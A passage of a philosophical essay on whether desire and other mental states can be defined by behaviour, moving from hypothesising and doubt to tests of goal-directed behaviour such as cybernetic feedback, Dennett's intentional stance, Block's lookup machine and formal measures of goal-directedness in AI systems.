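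Some evidence favours Schroeder's theory over Morillo's, which identifies activity in the same brain system with pleasure. Rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs produce pleasure without acting through it. The main difficulty for Schroeder is still the creature that has desires but can neither move nor feel. He can set aside our intuitions about it only if desire is a natural kind, like water, rather than whatever best fits our ordinary concept.

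### A cluster of features

Perhaps no single feature is essential to desire. On a cluster theory, a creature desires *p* if it has enough of the features that typically go with desiring *p*. Functionalists can accept this and hold that the desire is an inner state that causes those features. Interpretationists hold instead that the desire belongs to the whole creature, which has it because assuming so makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole.

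Alvarez holds a similar view. As Lauria and Deonna summarise it, she thinks desires are dispositions that can show themselves in actions, in speech, or in inner states such as looking forward to something. A glass can be fragile and never break, but a desire must show itself in at least one of these ways. We would not say that a man wants a holiday if he never thinks about holidays.

Cluster theories can accommodate Jock, the bereaved man and perhaps even the friend who wants the distant stuff to be water. But these theories leave open how many features are enough for desire, so in a disputed case their defenders can adjust the list of features to fit the verdict they already favour. Two such cases are the radio man, who has little except the disposition to act, and the Weather Watchers, who have nearly every feature except that disposition.

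| Theory | Does the radio man want radios on? | Do the Weather Watchers want sunshine? |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to do what one believes will help | Yes | No, unless a disposition that can never show itself counts |
| Function of producing action | Only if his state has that function and is not a malfunction | Probably not, since nothing in them ever produced action |
| Mental activity aimed at the end | Yes, if he looks for ways to turn them on | No, if they can perform no mental acts |
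| Pleasure | No, unless he enjoys their being on | Yes, if sunshine would please them |
| Belief in goodness, or apparent goodness | No | Yes, if they think sunshine good or it seems good to them |
| Directed attention | No, because he notices nothing in favour of it | Yes, if they keep noticing what is good about sunshine |
| Reward-based learning | Only if representing a radio as on drives learning in him | Only if representing sunshine drives learning in them |
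| Cluster of features | Doubtful, since he has so few of them | Probably, if the cluster does not require action |

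## Hypothesising, doubting and other states with no typical behaviour

Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to describe desires that nobody could act on, but other mental states have little obvious connection with behaviour even in ordinary people. A mycologist who finds an unfamiliar mushroom in the woods might hypothesise that it is safe to eat. If she believed this and was hungry, she might fry it. Because she only hypothesises it, she may take a sample to her laboratory, make a note, or just think about it on the way back to her car. She might do the same if she hypothesised that the mushroom was poisonous, because an analysis that tests one hypothesis also tests the other.

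People who want tea typically try to get it, though how they do so varies a great deal. But people don't seem to do anything in particular when they suppose, imagine or doubt something. To suppose that *p* is to treat *p* as true for some piece of reasoning, and to hypothesise that *p* is to suppose it as a possible answer to a question. Someone who is in doubt whether *p* has not settled on an answer.

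If every mental concept needs a behavioural analysis, so does hypothesising, and it is hard to see which behaviour that analysis would include. If only some do, we can ask why desire should be among them.

### Velleman on acting as if something were true

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman argued that supposing and imagining do have a typical effect on behaviour, but that it is the same effect that belief has. He accepted, as Stalnaker did, that believing *p* disposes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if *p* were true, but he denied that *only* beliefs do this. O’Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, sets out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

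1. People who suppose or imagine that *p* regard *p* as true, just as people who believe it do.
2. Regarding *p* as true consists in picturing the world so that one tends to behave as if *p* were true.
3. So states other than belief can dispose people to behave as if *p* were true.
4. The belief that *p* also disposes people to behave as if *p* were true.
5. So belief and these other states can have the same effect on behaviour.

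The phrase "regard as true" is meant to exclude desires. Shah and Velleman explain in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) that someone who assumes that *p* treats it as true, while someone who desires that *p* treats it as something *to be made* true. They call any attitude that treats its object as true "acceptance", so on their view belief is one of several forms of acceptance.

One of Velleman's supporting examples is a child pretending to be an elephant, who imagines that a chair is a pail of water and stretches an arm towards it as if the arm were a trunk. Velleman preferred to say that the child imagines being an elephant and acts on what he imagines, rather than that he wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants behave. Velleman thought the second explanation made the child sound "depressingly unchildlike". It also fails to explain how children invent new ways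 of pretending, or why they are better at it than adults, who have a firmer grip on the difference between fact and fiction.

*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, lists Velleman's other examples. In one, a man imagines talking to his boss and says out loud what he would like to tell him. In another, adapted from Hume, a man is hanging in a metal cage at a great height. He knows that the cage is secure, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars.

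Shah and Velleman distinguish belief from the other forms of acceptance not by behaviour but by its regulation for truth, meaning that people form, keep and give up beliefs in response to evidence. People adopt an assumption because it is useful in an argument or inquiry, and drop it when it stops being useful. The mycologist can assume that her mushroom is poisonous, work out what would follow, and then assume that it is safe, without learning anything in between. She cannot switch her beliefs like that. To decide whether to *believe* that the mushroom is safe, she has to consider whether it *is* safe, but she can decide whether to *suppose* that it is safe without considering this.

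Velleman's conclusion would also be a problem for the action-based theory of desire, which defines desire partly in terms of belief. If assumptions and fantasies move people just as beliefs do, the theory needs a way to distinguish beliefs from these states that doesn't rely on behaviour.

### Conjectures and countervailing beliefs

The handout attributes an obvious objection to a philosopher called Rosen. Adults who imagine that there is a bear on the table don't run away, even though they don't want to be eaten. Similarly, scientists who conjecture that a hypothesis is true will test it rather than act as if it were true.

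Velleman replied that imagining and conjecturing do motivate people to act, but that opposing beliefs counteract this motivation. The adults stay in their seats because they also believe that there is no bear. He added that people learn as they grow up to resist acting on their fantasies.

This reply works better for the bear than for the conjecture. The mycologist doesn't know whether her mushroom is poisonous, so she doesn't believe that it is. She does believe that it *may* be, which explains why she doesn't eat it. But to explain why she takes it to the laboratory, we have to add that she wants to find out.

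The reply is incomplete even for the bear example. As the handout points out, Velleman held that beliefs and imaginings dispose people to act in the same ways and differ only in how they are regulated. This makes it hard for him to explain why the belief that there is no bear regularly prevails over imagining that there is one.

Glüer and Wikforss (2013) argue in *Aiming at Truth* that it is not a coincidence that imaginings come with countervailing beliefs. A child who imagines that a chair is a pail of water knows that it is a chair, whereas people normally cannot *believe* that something is a pail of water while knowing that it isn't. People also keep what they imagine apart from the rest of what they think, which psychologists call quarantining. The child does not expect the chair to contain anything wet, and someone who wants to fly and imagines being an eagle does not jump off a cliff.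 Glüer and Wikforss doubt that children learn this restraint, because they seem to know that they are pretending even at fifteen months, when they first pretend that a piece of cloth is a pillow.

Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, adds an example in which the same thoughts have different effects depending on whether they are believed or imagined. Josh's uncle has died and left him one of two houses, either a large one by the sea or a small one in a district full of rats. In the first version, Josh believes that he has inherited the seaside house and daydreams in detail about life in the other. In the second, the belief and the daydream are swapped. Josh acts on his belief in both versions, looking for deals on surfboards in the first and for an exterminator in the second.

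Van Leeuwen concludes that Velleman's claim is ambiguous. The examples support a weaker reading, that imagining *sometimes* leads people to do what would satisfy their desires if what they imagine were true. But Velleman needs the stronger claim that imagining and believing have all the same characteristic effects on behaviour, and Josh's story is a clear counterexample to it.

### What pretending requires

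O'Brien's criticism is that, in pretending, imagining leads to action only with the help of beliefs about the real world. A child can daydream about being an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving. To act out the daydream, he must also want to do so and must connect it to the things around him. He has to let his arm stand for the trunk and the chair for the pail, and to believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach.

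Velleman might answer that the relevant imagining is already about real things, as when the child imagines of *his own arm* that it is a trunk. O'Brien replies that if she really came to believe she was an elephant, she would probably try to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed. No one who is only pretending feels moved to do any of this.

O'Brien traces the mistake to the phrase "behave as if *p* were true". It can mean behaving as one does when one takes *p* to be true, as believers do, or behaving *merely* as if *p* were true, without taking it to be, as pretenders do. On the first meaning, premise 2 is false of imagining. On the second, premises 2 and 4 are both false of belief, so the argument fails on either meaning. However, she does not conclude that we can define belief by its effects on action, because there may be more primitive states that guide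 action as beliefs do without the creature regarding anything as true.

Van Leeuwen is more willing to say that imagining guides action directly, but he thinks it does so only in certain settings. In third grade, he and his friend Chris were fighting imaginary monsters in a muddy field, using sticks for swords. Chris shouted that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris answered that he was *really* stuck, so Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to pull Chris's boot out of the mud. Van Leeuwen had acted on what he imagined only while he believed they were playing, whereas his beliefs about the field and the mud could affect his actions throughout.

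He calls belief the "practical ground" of imagining. Beliefs can guide action in any setting, they represent which setting the person is in, and people rely on them to choose whether to act on other attitudes. He argues that only beliefs could play this part. If a person used another imagining to recognise that she was in a game, that imagining would work only in its own setting, so she would need something else to recognise *that* setting, and so on without end.

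The account also covers hypotheses, which people use in the setting of inquiry. When the mycologist believes she is running a test, she uses her hypothesis to work out what result to expect and which chemicals to look for. At dinner she still has the hypothesis, but she doesn't put the mushroom in the soup. Van Leeuwen can therefore explain Rosen's scientist without attributing a countervailing belief to her. But on his account hypothesising has no typical behaviour of its own, because what the mycologist does with her hypothesis depends on what she believes about her situation and what she wants from the test.

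*Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, a recent conference paper, makes a similar objection to Van Leeuwen's later work. It argues that someone can daydream about being in Spain and do nothing, so imagery alone does not explain why anyone starts to pretend. The paper proposes that an imagined course of action can motivate people directly if they want its result and are confident enough that it will work, even if the confidence is only a feeling. A critic could reply that such confidence is very close to a belief about means. Even if it isn't, the proposal still requires a desire before imagining leads to action.

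### Doubt and the desire to know

Doubt seems less closely tied to action than supposing is, because a person in doubt has not adopted *p* even for the sake of argument. In an 1872 draft, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that beliefs shape our actions and that "Doubt never has such an effect." His example was the Assassins, the followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, who went to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. Peirce argued that they would not have done so if they had doubted this.

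But Peirce thought that doubt has an effect of its own. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he described it as an uneasy state from which people struggle to free themselves, and he called this struggle inquiry. He compared doubt to the irritation of a nerve and inquiry to the reflex that follows. A belief, by contrast, leaves a person ready to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, without making them act at once.

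His contrast between doubt and belief is too sharp if doubting means having middling confidence. A man who is unsure whether it will rain may take an umbrella, and Ramsey's traveller went out of her way to ask for directions because she was unsure of her route. On Ramsey's model, middling confidence guides choice just as high confidence does.

In "Question-Directed Attitudes" (2013), Jane Friedman argues that some states of this kind, including wondering and being curious, are attitudes to questions rather than propositions. The mycologist can wonder *whether* the mushroom is safe or *which* toxin it contains, but she can't, in the same sense, wonder *that* it is safe. If Friedman is right, Velleman's formula does not apply to wondering, because a question is neither true nor false and so nobody can act as if it were true.

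Friedman treats suspending judgement in the same way. Someone who has never heard of the mushroom has no belief about whether it is safe, but has not suspended judgement about it either. In "Why Suspend Judging?" (2017), she argues that to suspend judgement on a question is to have an inquiring attitude towards it. This fits the mycologist, who would carry out the same tests whether she asked herself if the mushroom was safe or if it was unsafe, because these are the same question.

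Peirce and Friedman both connect doubt with inquiry, so a behaviourist might try to define doubt as a disposition to inquire. But inquiry, like moving to another town, has no characteristic movement. Looking through a microscope, telephoning a colleague and sitting still to think count as inquiry only because each might help to answer the question. A disposition to inquire is therefore a disposition to do whatever one believes will help to find out. On the action-based theory, that is a *desire* to find out.

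A person can also be in doubt without wanting to find out. Suppose a man has found a lump on his neck and doesn't know whether it is cancer. He puts off seeing a doctor because he would rather not know. He is in doubt, perhaps painfully so, but he is disposed to avoid inquiry. Similarly, anyone who considers whether the number of hairs on Nora's head is even will suspend judgement, but almost nobody will start counting.

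Peirce could dismiss the question about Nora's hair, because he denied that phrasing a sentence as a question is enough to produce real doubt. The man with the lump is harder to dismiss, since his doubt keeps him awake. Peirce recognised that people sometimes protect their opinions by avoiding evidence, and recalled someone begging him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. This suggests that doubt leads to inquiry in people who want to know the answer, but may lead to something quite different in people who don't.

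### Ryle's motionless thinker

Rodin's statue *Le Penseur* shows a man sitting in thought with his chin on his hand. He may be composing a poem, looking for a flaw in a proof or wondering whether to sell his house, and he would look the same in each case. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* attacked the idea that intelligent action is action monitored by a silent inner process. But Bernard Williams reports in *Ryle remembered*, in the London Review of Books, that Ryle felt the book had left unexplained what people are doing when they sit and think in silence.

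In a 1968 lecture, "The Thinking of Thoughts: What is 'Le Penseur' Doing?", Ryle compared two boys who each contract an eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to an accomplice. Their movements are the same, but the winker moves his eyelid *in order to* send a signal. Sending the signal is not a second, hidden act in addition to the movement. Ryle suggested that, in the same way, a thinker may be muttering words that someone else could mutter idly or recite from memory. The muttering is thinking because of its purpose, such as seeing whether a line of argument leads anywhere.

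The comparison explains how a wink differs from a twitch, but it helps less with silent thinking. An onlooker can see the boy's eyelid but has nothing similar to see when someone silently runs through an argument. Ryle's explanation also depends on what the thinker is *trying* to do, so even if it succeeds, it explains thinking in terms of purposes rather than behaviour alone. He was still working on the problem when he spoke to the broadcaster Bryan Magee in the winter of 1970–1. According to *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, he said that he had collected various items, including a hat, a cap and a mackintosh, but apparently he still had no peg to hang them on.

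Schlosser thinks that no behaviourist can solve this problem. Behaviourists recognise only dispositions to behave and the behaviour that manifests them. If Nora silently tells herself that the shop will be shut, this is not a disposition, because it happens at a particular moment. It appears to manifest her belief, just as saying it aloud would, but it isn't overt behaviour. Schlosser argues that behaviourists have no other category for it. The same goes for a mental image of the shop.

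Some opponents of mental representation say that an image is a re-enactment of perception, and one could similarly call inner speech a re-enactment of speaking aloud. Schlosser asks what kind of thing this re-enactment is. It can't be perception, since the imagined shop is not in view, and it can't be outward behaviour. Saying that it happens "in the mind" only repeats what needed explaining.

The psychologist John B. Watson gave a more literal answer, that silent thought consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles. In 1947 Scott Smith, a doctor, let his colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that stops the muscles from working. He reported that he had been able to think clearly throughout. Ryle was right that children learn to talk aloud before they talk silently, but this explains how people acquire inner speech, not what it is.

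Schlosser's objection is convincing against the view that *everything* mental is either behaviour or a disposition to behave, but it is weaker against a dispositional theory of desire. A desire is at least the right sort of thing to be a disposition, since Nora can want to live a long life while she is fast asleep. Inner speech, by contrast, is an episode with a beginning and an end.

### Identifying states by their links to other states

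Functionalists can include hypothesising in the network of causes and effects that the Ramsey-Lewis method describes. A very small theory, with *h* standing for the mycologist's hypothesis that the mushroom is safe, might run:

*Finding an unfamiliar mushroom with no obvious signs of poison tends to cause h. Together with what she knows about fungi, h tends to cause her to expect that a test will find no toxins. If a test finds none, h tends to give way to a belief that the mushroom is safe. If a test finds some, h tends to disappear.*

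None of these clauses mentions anything that people typically do when they hypothesise. Yet together they distinguish *h* from the hypothesis that the mushroom is poisonous, which would lead her to run the same test in the same laboratory but with the opposite expectation. The two states differ in their links to other states, even though they lead to the same behaviour. Functionalists can treat inner speech similarly. In Schlosser's view, it consists of mental representations that occur at particular times, and functionalists can say that these result from beliefs and lead to further thoughts.

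Some dispositional theories of belief have moved in the same direction. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) includes dispositions to draw conclusions, so someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Glüer and Wikforss likewise think philosophers have concentrated too much on how beliefs lead to action and neglected how they give people reasons for further beliefs. These additions make the accounts more plausible, but drawing a conclusion is not outward behaviour.

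Functionalists therefore have to concede that some mental states are connected to behaviour only through several others, even though behaviour helps to define the network as a whole. If hypothesising can be defined by its links to expectations and beliefs, then perhaps desire can be defined partly by its links to pleasure and attention. Functionalism gives no general reason to expect action to be the most important part of any particular state's role, so a reason to think this of desire has to come from something about desire itself.

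### Whether desire is closer to action

Hypothesising and doubting need a desire before they lead anyone to act, but most desires also need beliefs. The need for a desire is therefore a weak reason to think that desire is closer to action than hypothesising or doubting.

A better reason is that we can say what all the actions that come from a desire have in common. When Nora acts because she wants tea, she does what she thinks will get her some. Actions that come from a belief have something similar in common. If Nora believes the caddy is full, she may make tea, offer some to a guest or hide the caddy from a thief, depending on what she wants, and each action makes sense as a way of getting what she wants if the caddy is full. Actions based on a supposition are unified in this way only within the setting in which she makes the supposition. Actions that come from doubt are unified when she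 is trying to find something out, and then they come from her desire to know the answer.

Desire is therefore more closely connected with action than doubt or hypothesising is, but no more closely than belief is. A difference between desire and belief also favours the action-based theory. Filling the kettle can help to satisfy Nora's desire for tea, whereas the mycologist's work in her laboratory can only show whether the mushroom is safe, not make it safe. It is therefore natural to mention action when explaining what it is to want something, since people usually bring about what they want by acting.

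But the connection is between action and the *satisfaction* of a desire, and some desires are ones no action could satisfy. The bereaved man's desire would be satisfied if his wife came back, but he can do nothing to bring her back. We understand what he wants as we understand what Nora wants, by knowing what would satisfy the desire, and his case gives us no reason to think that wanting her back consists in being disposed to act.

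## When behaviour counts as directed at a goal

The bereaved man wants something that no behaviour could bring about. The opposite problem is that nearly everything behaves in a way that would satisfy some desire, if we can choose the desire to fit the behaviour. Sayre-McCord notes that we could describe a rock as wanting to make people happy, and as believing that the best way to do so is to stay passive and let gravity and slingshots push it around. This description fits everything the rock does. We can't rule it out on the grounds that the rock does nothing, since people sometimes do nothing on purpose.

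Sayre-McCord argues that behaving in more complex ways than a rock isn't enough for having reasons. He borrows William Lycan's example of the Tin Foil Man, who is hollow and moves only because someone on a rooftop pulls him about with magnets. The man's movements can be as complex as we like, and we could make sense of them all by attributing reasons to him, but Sayre-McCord thinks he has none because his head is empty. Sayre-McCord instead requires an inner system that represents the world and guides behaviour. This requirement excludes both the rock and the Tin Foil Man, but an observer who has only the behaviour to go on can't tell whether something meets it.

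First impressions don't help us tell whether behaviour is directed at a goal either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an animation by Heider and Simmel of moving triangles and circles, in which viewers reported seeing pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Justin Barrett suggests a possible explanation: mistaking a bush for a predator harms an animal much less than mistaking a predator for a bush, so we evolved to see agents too readily.

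We therefore need a test for goal attribution, the claim that a system's behaviour is directed at a particular outcome. Three influential tests ask whether the behaviour involves feedback from the goal, whether it occurs because of what it tends to bring about, and whether treating the system as rational improves our predictions.

### Feedback from the goal

The first test comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The paper grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* proposed studying any object through its output and how that output relates to its input, ignoring the object's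 internal structure.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They thought such behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the object's course when it would otherwise miss. A torpedo that homes in on a ship turns when the ship turns. A clock is useful but is not moving towards a final condition, and a falling rock does not correct its path.

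The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised this account in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue, and Taylor answered them. He objected that the definition of purpose includes almost everything, because almost everything ends up in some definite relation to something else, as a stone does when it rolls into a ditch. Requiring feedback narrows the definition, but perhaps not enough. If we push a marble up the side of a bowl, it rolls back towards the bottom, and an engineer could describe this as negative feedback.

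Taylor's other objection was that people pursue things that aren't there. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone receives no signals from it, and Nora receives none from the tea when she reaches into an empty caddy. One could answer that the signals need not come from the goal itself, so long as something in the system compares the present situation with a record of what the system is to achieve. This seems a good answer, but it relies on an inner record of the goal, and the 1943 paper was meant to account for goal-directed behaviour without referring to anything inside the system.

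### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves, as when we say that Nora filled the kettle in order to make tea. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor argued that behaviour is directed at a goal if it occurs because the goal requires it. Larry Wright gave a similar account in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). According to Wright, a system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

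1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition does not require the future to affect the past. Nora fills her kettle partly because she knows that filling kettles has tended to lead to tea. An animal may repeat a movement because it led to food last time. Over many generations, natural selection can also preserve a behaviour because of its past effects. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) argues that selection is mechanistic but accounts for end-directed structures, and that biologists can't do without teleological explanations of them.

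On Wright's account, the rock isn't lying still in order to make people happy, because even though its lying still may make them happy, that isn't why it does so. Nora's reaching into the empty caddy can still count as directed at getting tea, because reaching into tea caddies tends to produce tea.

But the account excludes some goals that people have, such as building a perpetual motion machine, which no behaviour tends to bring about. We could solve this by including the agent's beliefs, as the definition of desire does, but then we would already be treating the system as having a mind.

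The account also includes too much. Christopher Boorse raised this objection to Wright's related theory of functions in 1976, using the example of a scientist whose hose springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak continues because it keeps him unconscious, so it seems to satisfy both conditions, but the hose isn't leaking *in order to* keep him unconscious. The nervous tennis player also seems to satisfy them, though he is trying to avoid a double fault.

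### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett starts from how we predict what a thing will do. We can take what he calls the physical stance and work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. If it is an artefact, we can take the design stance and assume that it will work as its makers intended. Or we can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

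Dennett held that having beliefs is nothing more than "being a system whose behavior is reliably predicted via the intentional strategy" (quoted by Sayre-McCord). On this view, called interpretationism, Nora wants tea if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that desire.

We could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. Dennett's answer was that this description gives us no predictions we did not already have. For a stone in flight, a description in terms of goals makes matters worse. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path.

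One objection is that predictive gain depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in Nora's kitchen would predict her no better by assuming that she wants tea. Nora would then seem to have desires relative to us but not relative to this being. Dennett replied that the being would miss a real pattern. Even if it predicted each of Nora's movements perfectly, it would not see that filling the kettle and walking to the café are both ways of getting tea.

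*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a more cautious view, that the usefulness of the intentional stance is good evidence of real agency. On this view, one can accept Dennett's test without accepting that passing it is all there is to being an agent.

The Tin Foil Man is a harder case for Dennett than the lectern, because attributing reasons to him would improve our predictions of what he does. But the predictions work only while the person on the roof is moving him for those reasons. If that person went home, the Tin Foil Man would stand still in the path of a bus. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the goals to the person on the roof, or to the two of them together, though an observer who didn't see that person wouldn't know this.

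### The thermostat

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It easily passes the feedback test, since the room's temperature both controls the heater and depends on it.

Wright's test gives a less clear result for the thermostat. Switching on the heater tends to warm the room, and the switch is there because its makers knew this. In that sense the behaviour occurs because of its results. But if we disconnect the heater, the thermostat still closes its switch whenever the room gets cold, although this no longer warms anything. Nora, by contrast, would stop putting the kettle on the hob if she found that the gas was off. The thermostat's behaviour depends on its usefulness only through the people who designed it.

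Charles Taylor set a stricter standard, which the thermostat fails. He held that behaviour is goal-directed only if the most basic laws governing it refer to goals, and the laws that govern a thermostat are those of ordinary physics. But if neuroscientists could explain Nora's movements by ordinary physical laws, her behaviour would fail this standard too.

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because it is about equally simple to describe it as following a rule, to start heating if the temperature is below the setting, or as having a goal, to keep the temperature close to the setting. Since describing the goal adds little to describing the rule, it is hard to see what difference it could make whether the thermostat "really" has a goal. We should expect such borderline cases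 if being directed at a goal is a matter of degree.

### Block's machine

Nora's twin, who runs on an inner list that pairs every situation with a movement, resembles a machine that Ned Block described in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Block's machine converses by typed messages. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that remark and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. It will converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.

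Nobody could build such a machine. If a judge could make any of a million remarks at each of fifteen turns, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of remarks, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some philosophers conclude that we can ignore the machine, since anything that behaved so well would have to work in some cleverer way. That makes behaviour good evidence of how a system works inside. But it does not answer Block's main point, because if two systems could behave identically while only one was intelligent, then intelligence does not *consist* in behaviour.

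The objection applies to any test that depends only on behaviour. Suppose a similar list controls a robot that fetches tea. The robot goes round obstacles and tries a second shop when the first is shut, and we can predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we can predict Nora's. Wright's test may tell the robot and Nora apart, since the programmers put each entry on the list because they saw that it would lead to tea. But a test that depends on why the entries are there isn't purely behavioural.

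One could reply that being directed at a goal requires less than intelligence or desire does. We could then say that the robot's behaviour is directed at fetching tea, as the torpedo's is directed at the ship, and deny that the robot wants anything. For someone in the torpedo's path, this weaker claim may be all that matters. But it would be a mistake to infer from it that the robot has a desire.

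### Agents and devices

AI researchers have tried to turn Dennett's stance into a calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions precise enough to let researchers measure goals and beliefs in an AI system, including definitions that could show the system has none.

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. If it is a *device*, a rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an *agent*, it has a goal and usually does what would best achieve it, with occasional mistakes. Let *D* be the probability that the device hypotheses, averaged together, give to the behaviour we observed, and let *G* be the same for the agent hypotheses. If we thought at the start that the two kinds were equally likely, then by Bayes' rule:

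P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device's move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the device hypotheses. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it counted as a device.

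These results agree with what most people would say, but they depend on which hypotheses the researchers included. Someone watching the triangle turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation could not favour that description. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classed it as an agent only after the researchers allowed agents to change their goals; before that, it classed the triangle as a device.

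We could try to avoid such choices by including every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter programs more weight. But as Orseau and colleagues point out, a device's program could contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so we can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. However long we watched, the agent description could be ahead by only that amount. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against a device that plans.

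Block's machine would get the same result as a person, because the calculation uses only inputs and outputs. Orseau and colleagues seem content with this kind of result. Their example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal.

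### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a choice between agent and device. We start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better we can predict the system by supposing that it pursues this goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

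To do this we need to know what a system with that goal would do, and it may not pursue the goal perfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single choice between *A* and *B* with utilities *U*(*A*) and *U*(*B*), the policies they get have this form:

P(*A*) = e^(β*U*(*A*)) / (e^(β*U*(*A*)) + e^(β*U*(*B*)))

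β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more often. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting policy of this kind gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

Suppose that *A* is worth 1 and *B* is worth 0, and that an agent picks *A* 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also picks *A* with probability 0.9, which requires β to be about 2.2. Random guessing gives each option a probability of ½, so the score is:

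0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln ½ ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| How often the agent picks *A* | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, perhaps surprisingly, an agent that reliably avoids *A* scores as high as one that reliably picks it. This is because the utility function helps us predict what the agent does in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, though they mention that one could give the agent that avoids *A* a negative score.

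They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance. Evidence adds up, so twenty independent choices by the 90% agent would give about 7.4 nats, making its record typically about 1,600 times more likely if it has the goal than if it chooses at random. Hard goals produce higher scores because success is stronger evidence that a system was trying when fewer ways of behaving would succeed. In one experiment, agents moved optimally through a grid towards a target region beside a cliff. The score for reaching the region was 37.8 when it was one square long and 16.8 when it was three.

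### Whether a tic scores highest

An agent that always picks *A* gets the maximum score, and it seems that a person with a tic would too. If Ryle's boy with the twitch contracts his eyelid at every opportunity, we can predict him perfectly by supposing that his goal is to contract it. The boy who winks as a signal, and only when his accomplice is looking, is no more predictable.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that if we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system without randomness gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. They therefore let us define candidate goals over other variables, such as the resulting state of the world, and mention penalising complicated utility functions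 as an alternative. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect.

The example of a mouse shows how the restriction works. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. A mouse with a tic that makes it always go left gets the cheese half the time. If we predict that this mouse will go towards the cheese with probability *p*, our average log probability is ½ ln *p* + ½ ln (1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. That is no better than guessing, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, although its behaviour is completely predictable.

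But the same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of *being on the left*, which is a state of the world, not an action. So excluding actions is not enough. The boy's twitch reliably makes his eye dark for a moment, so he would get a high score for wanting that. We can avoid these high scores only by leaving such goals off the list, or by changing the situation so that the same movement no longer has the same effect.

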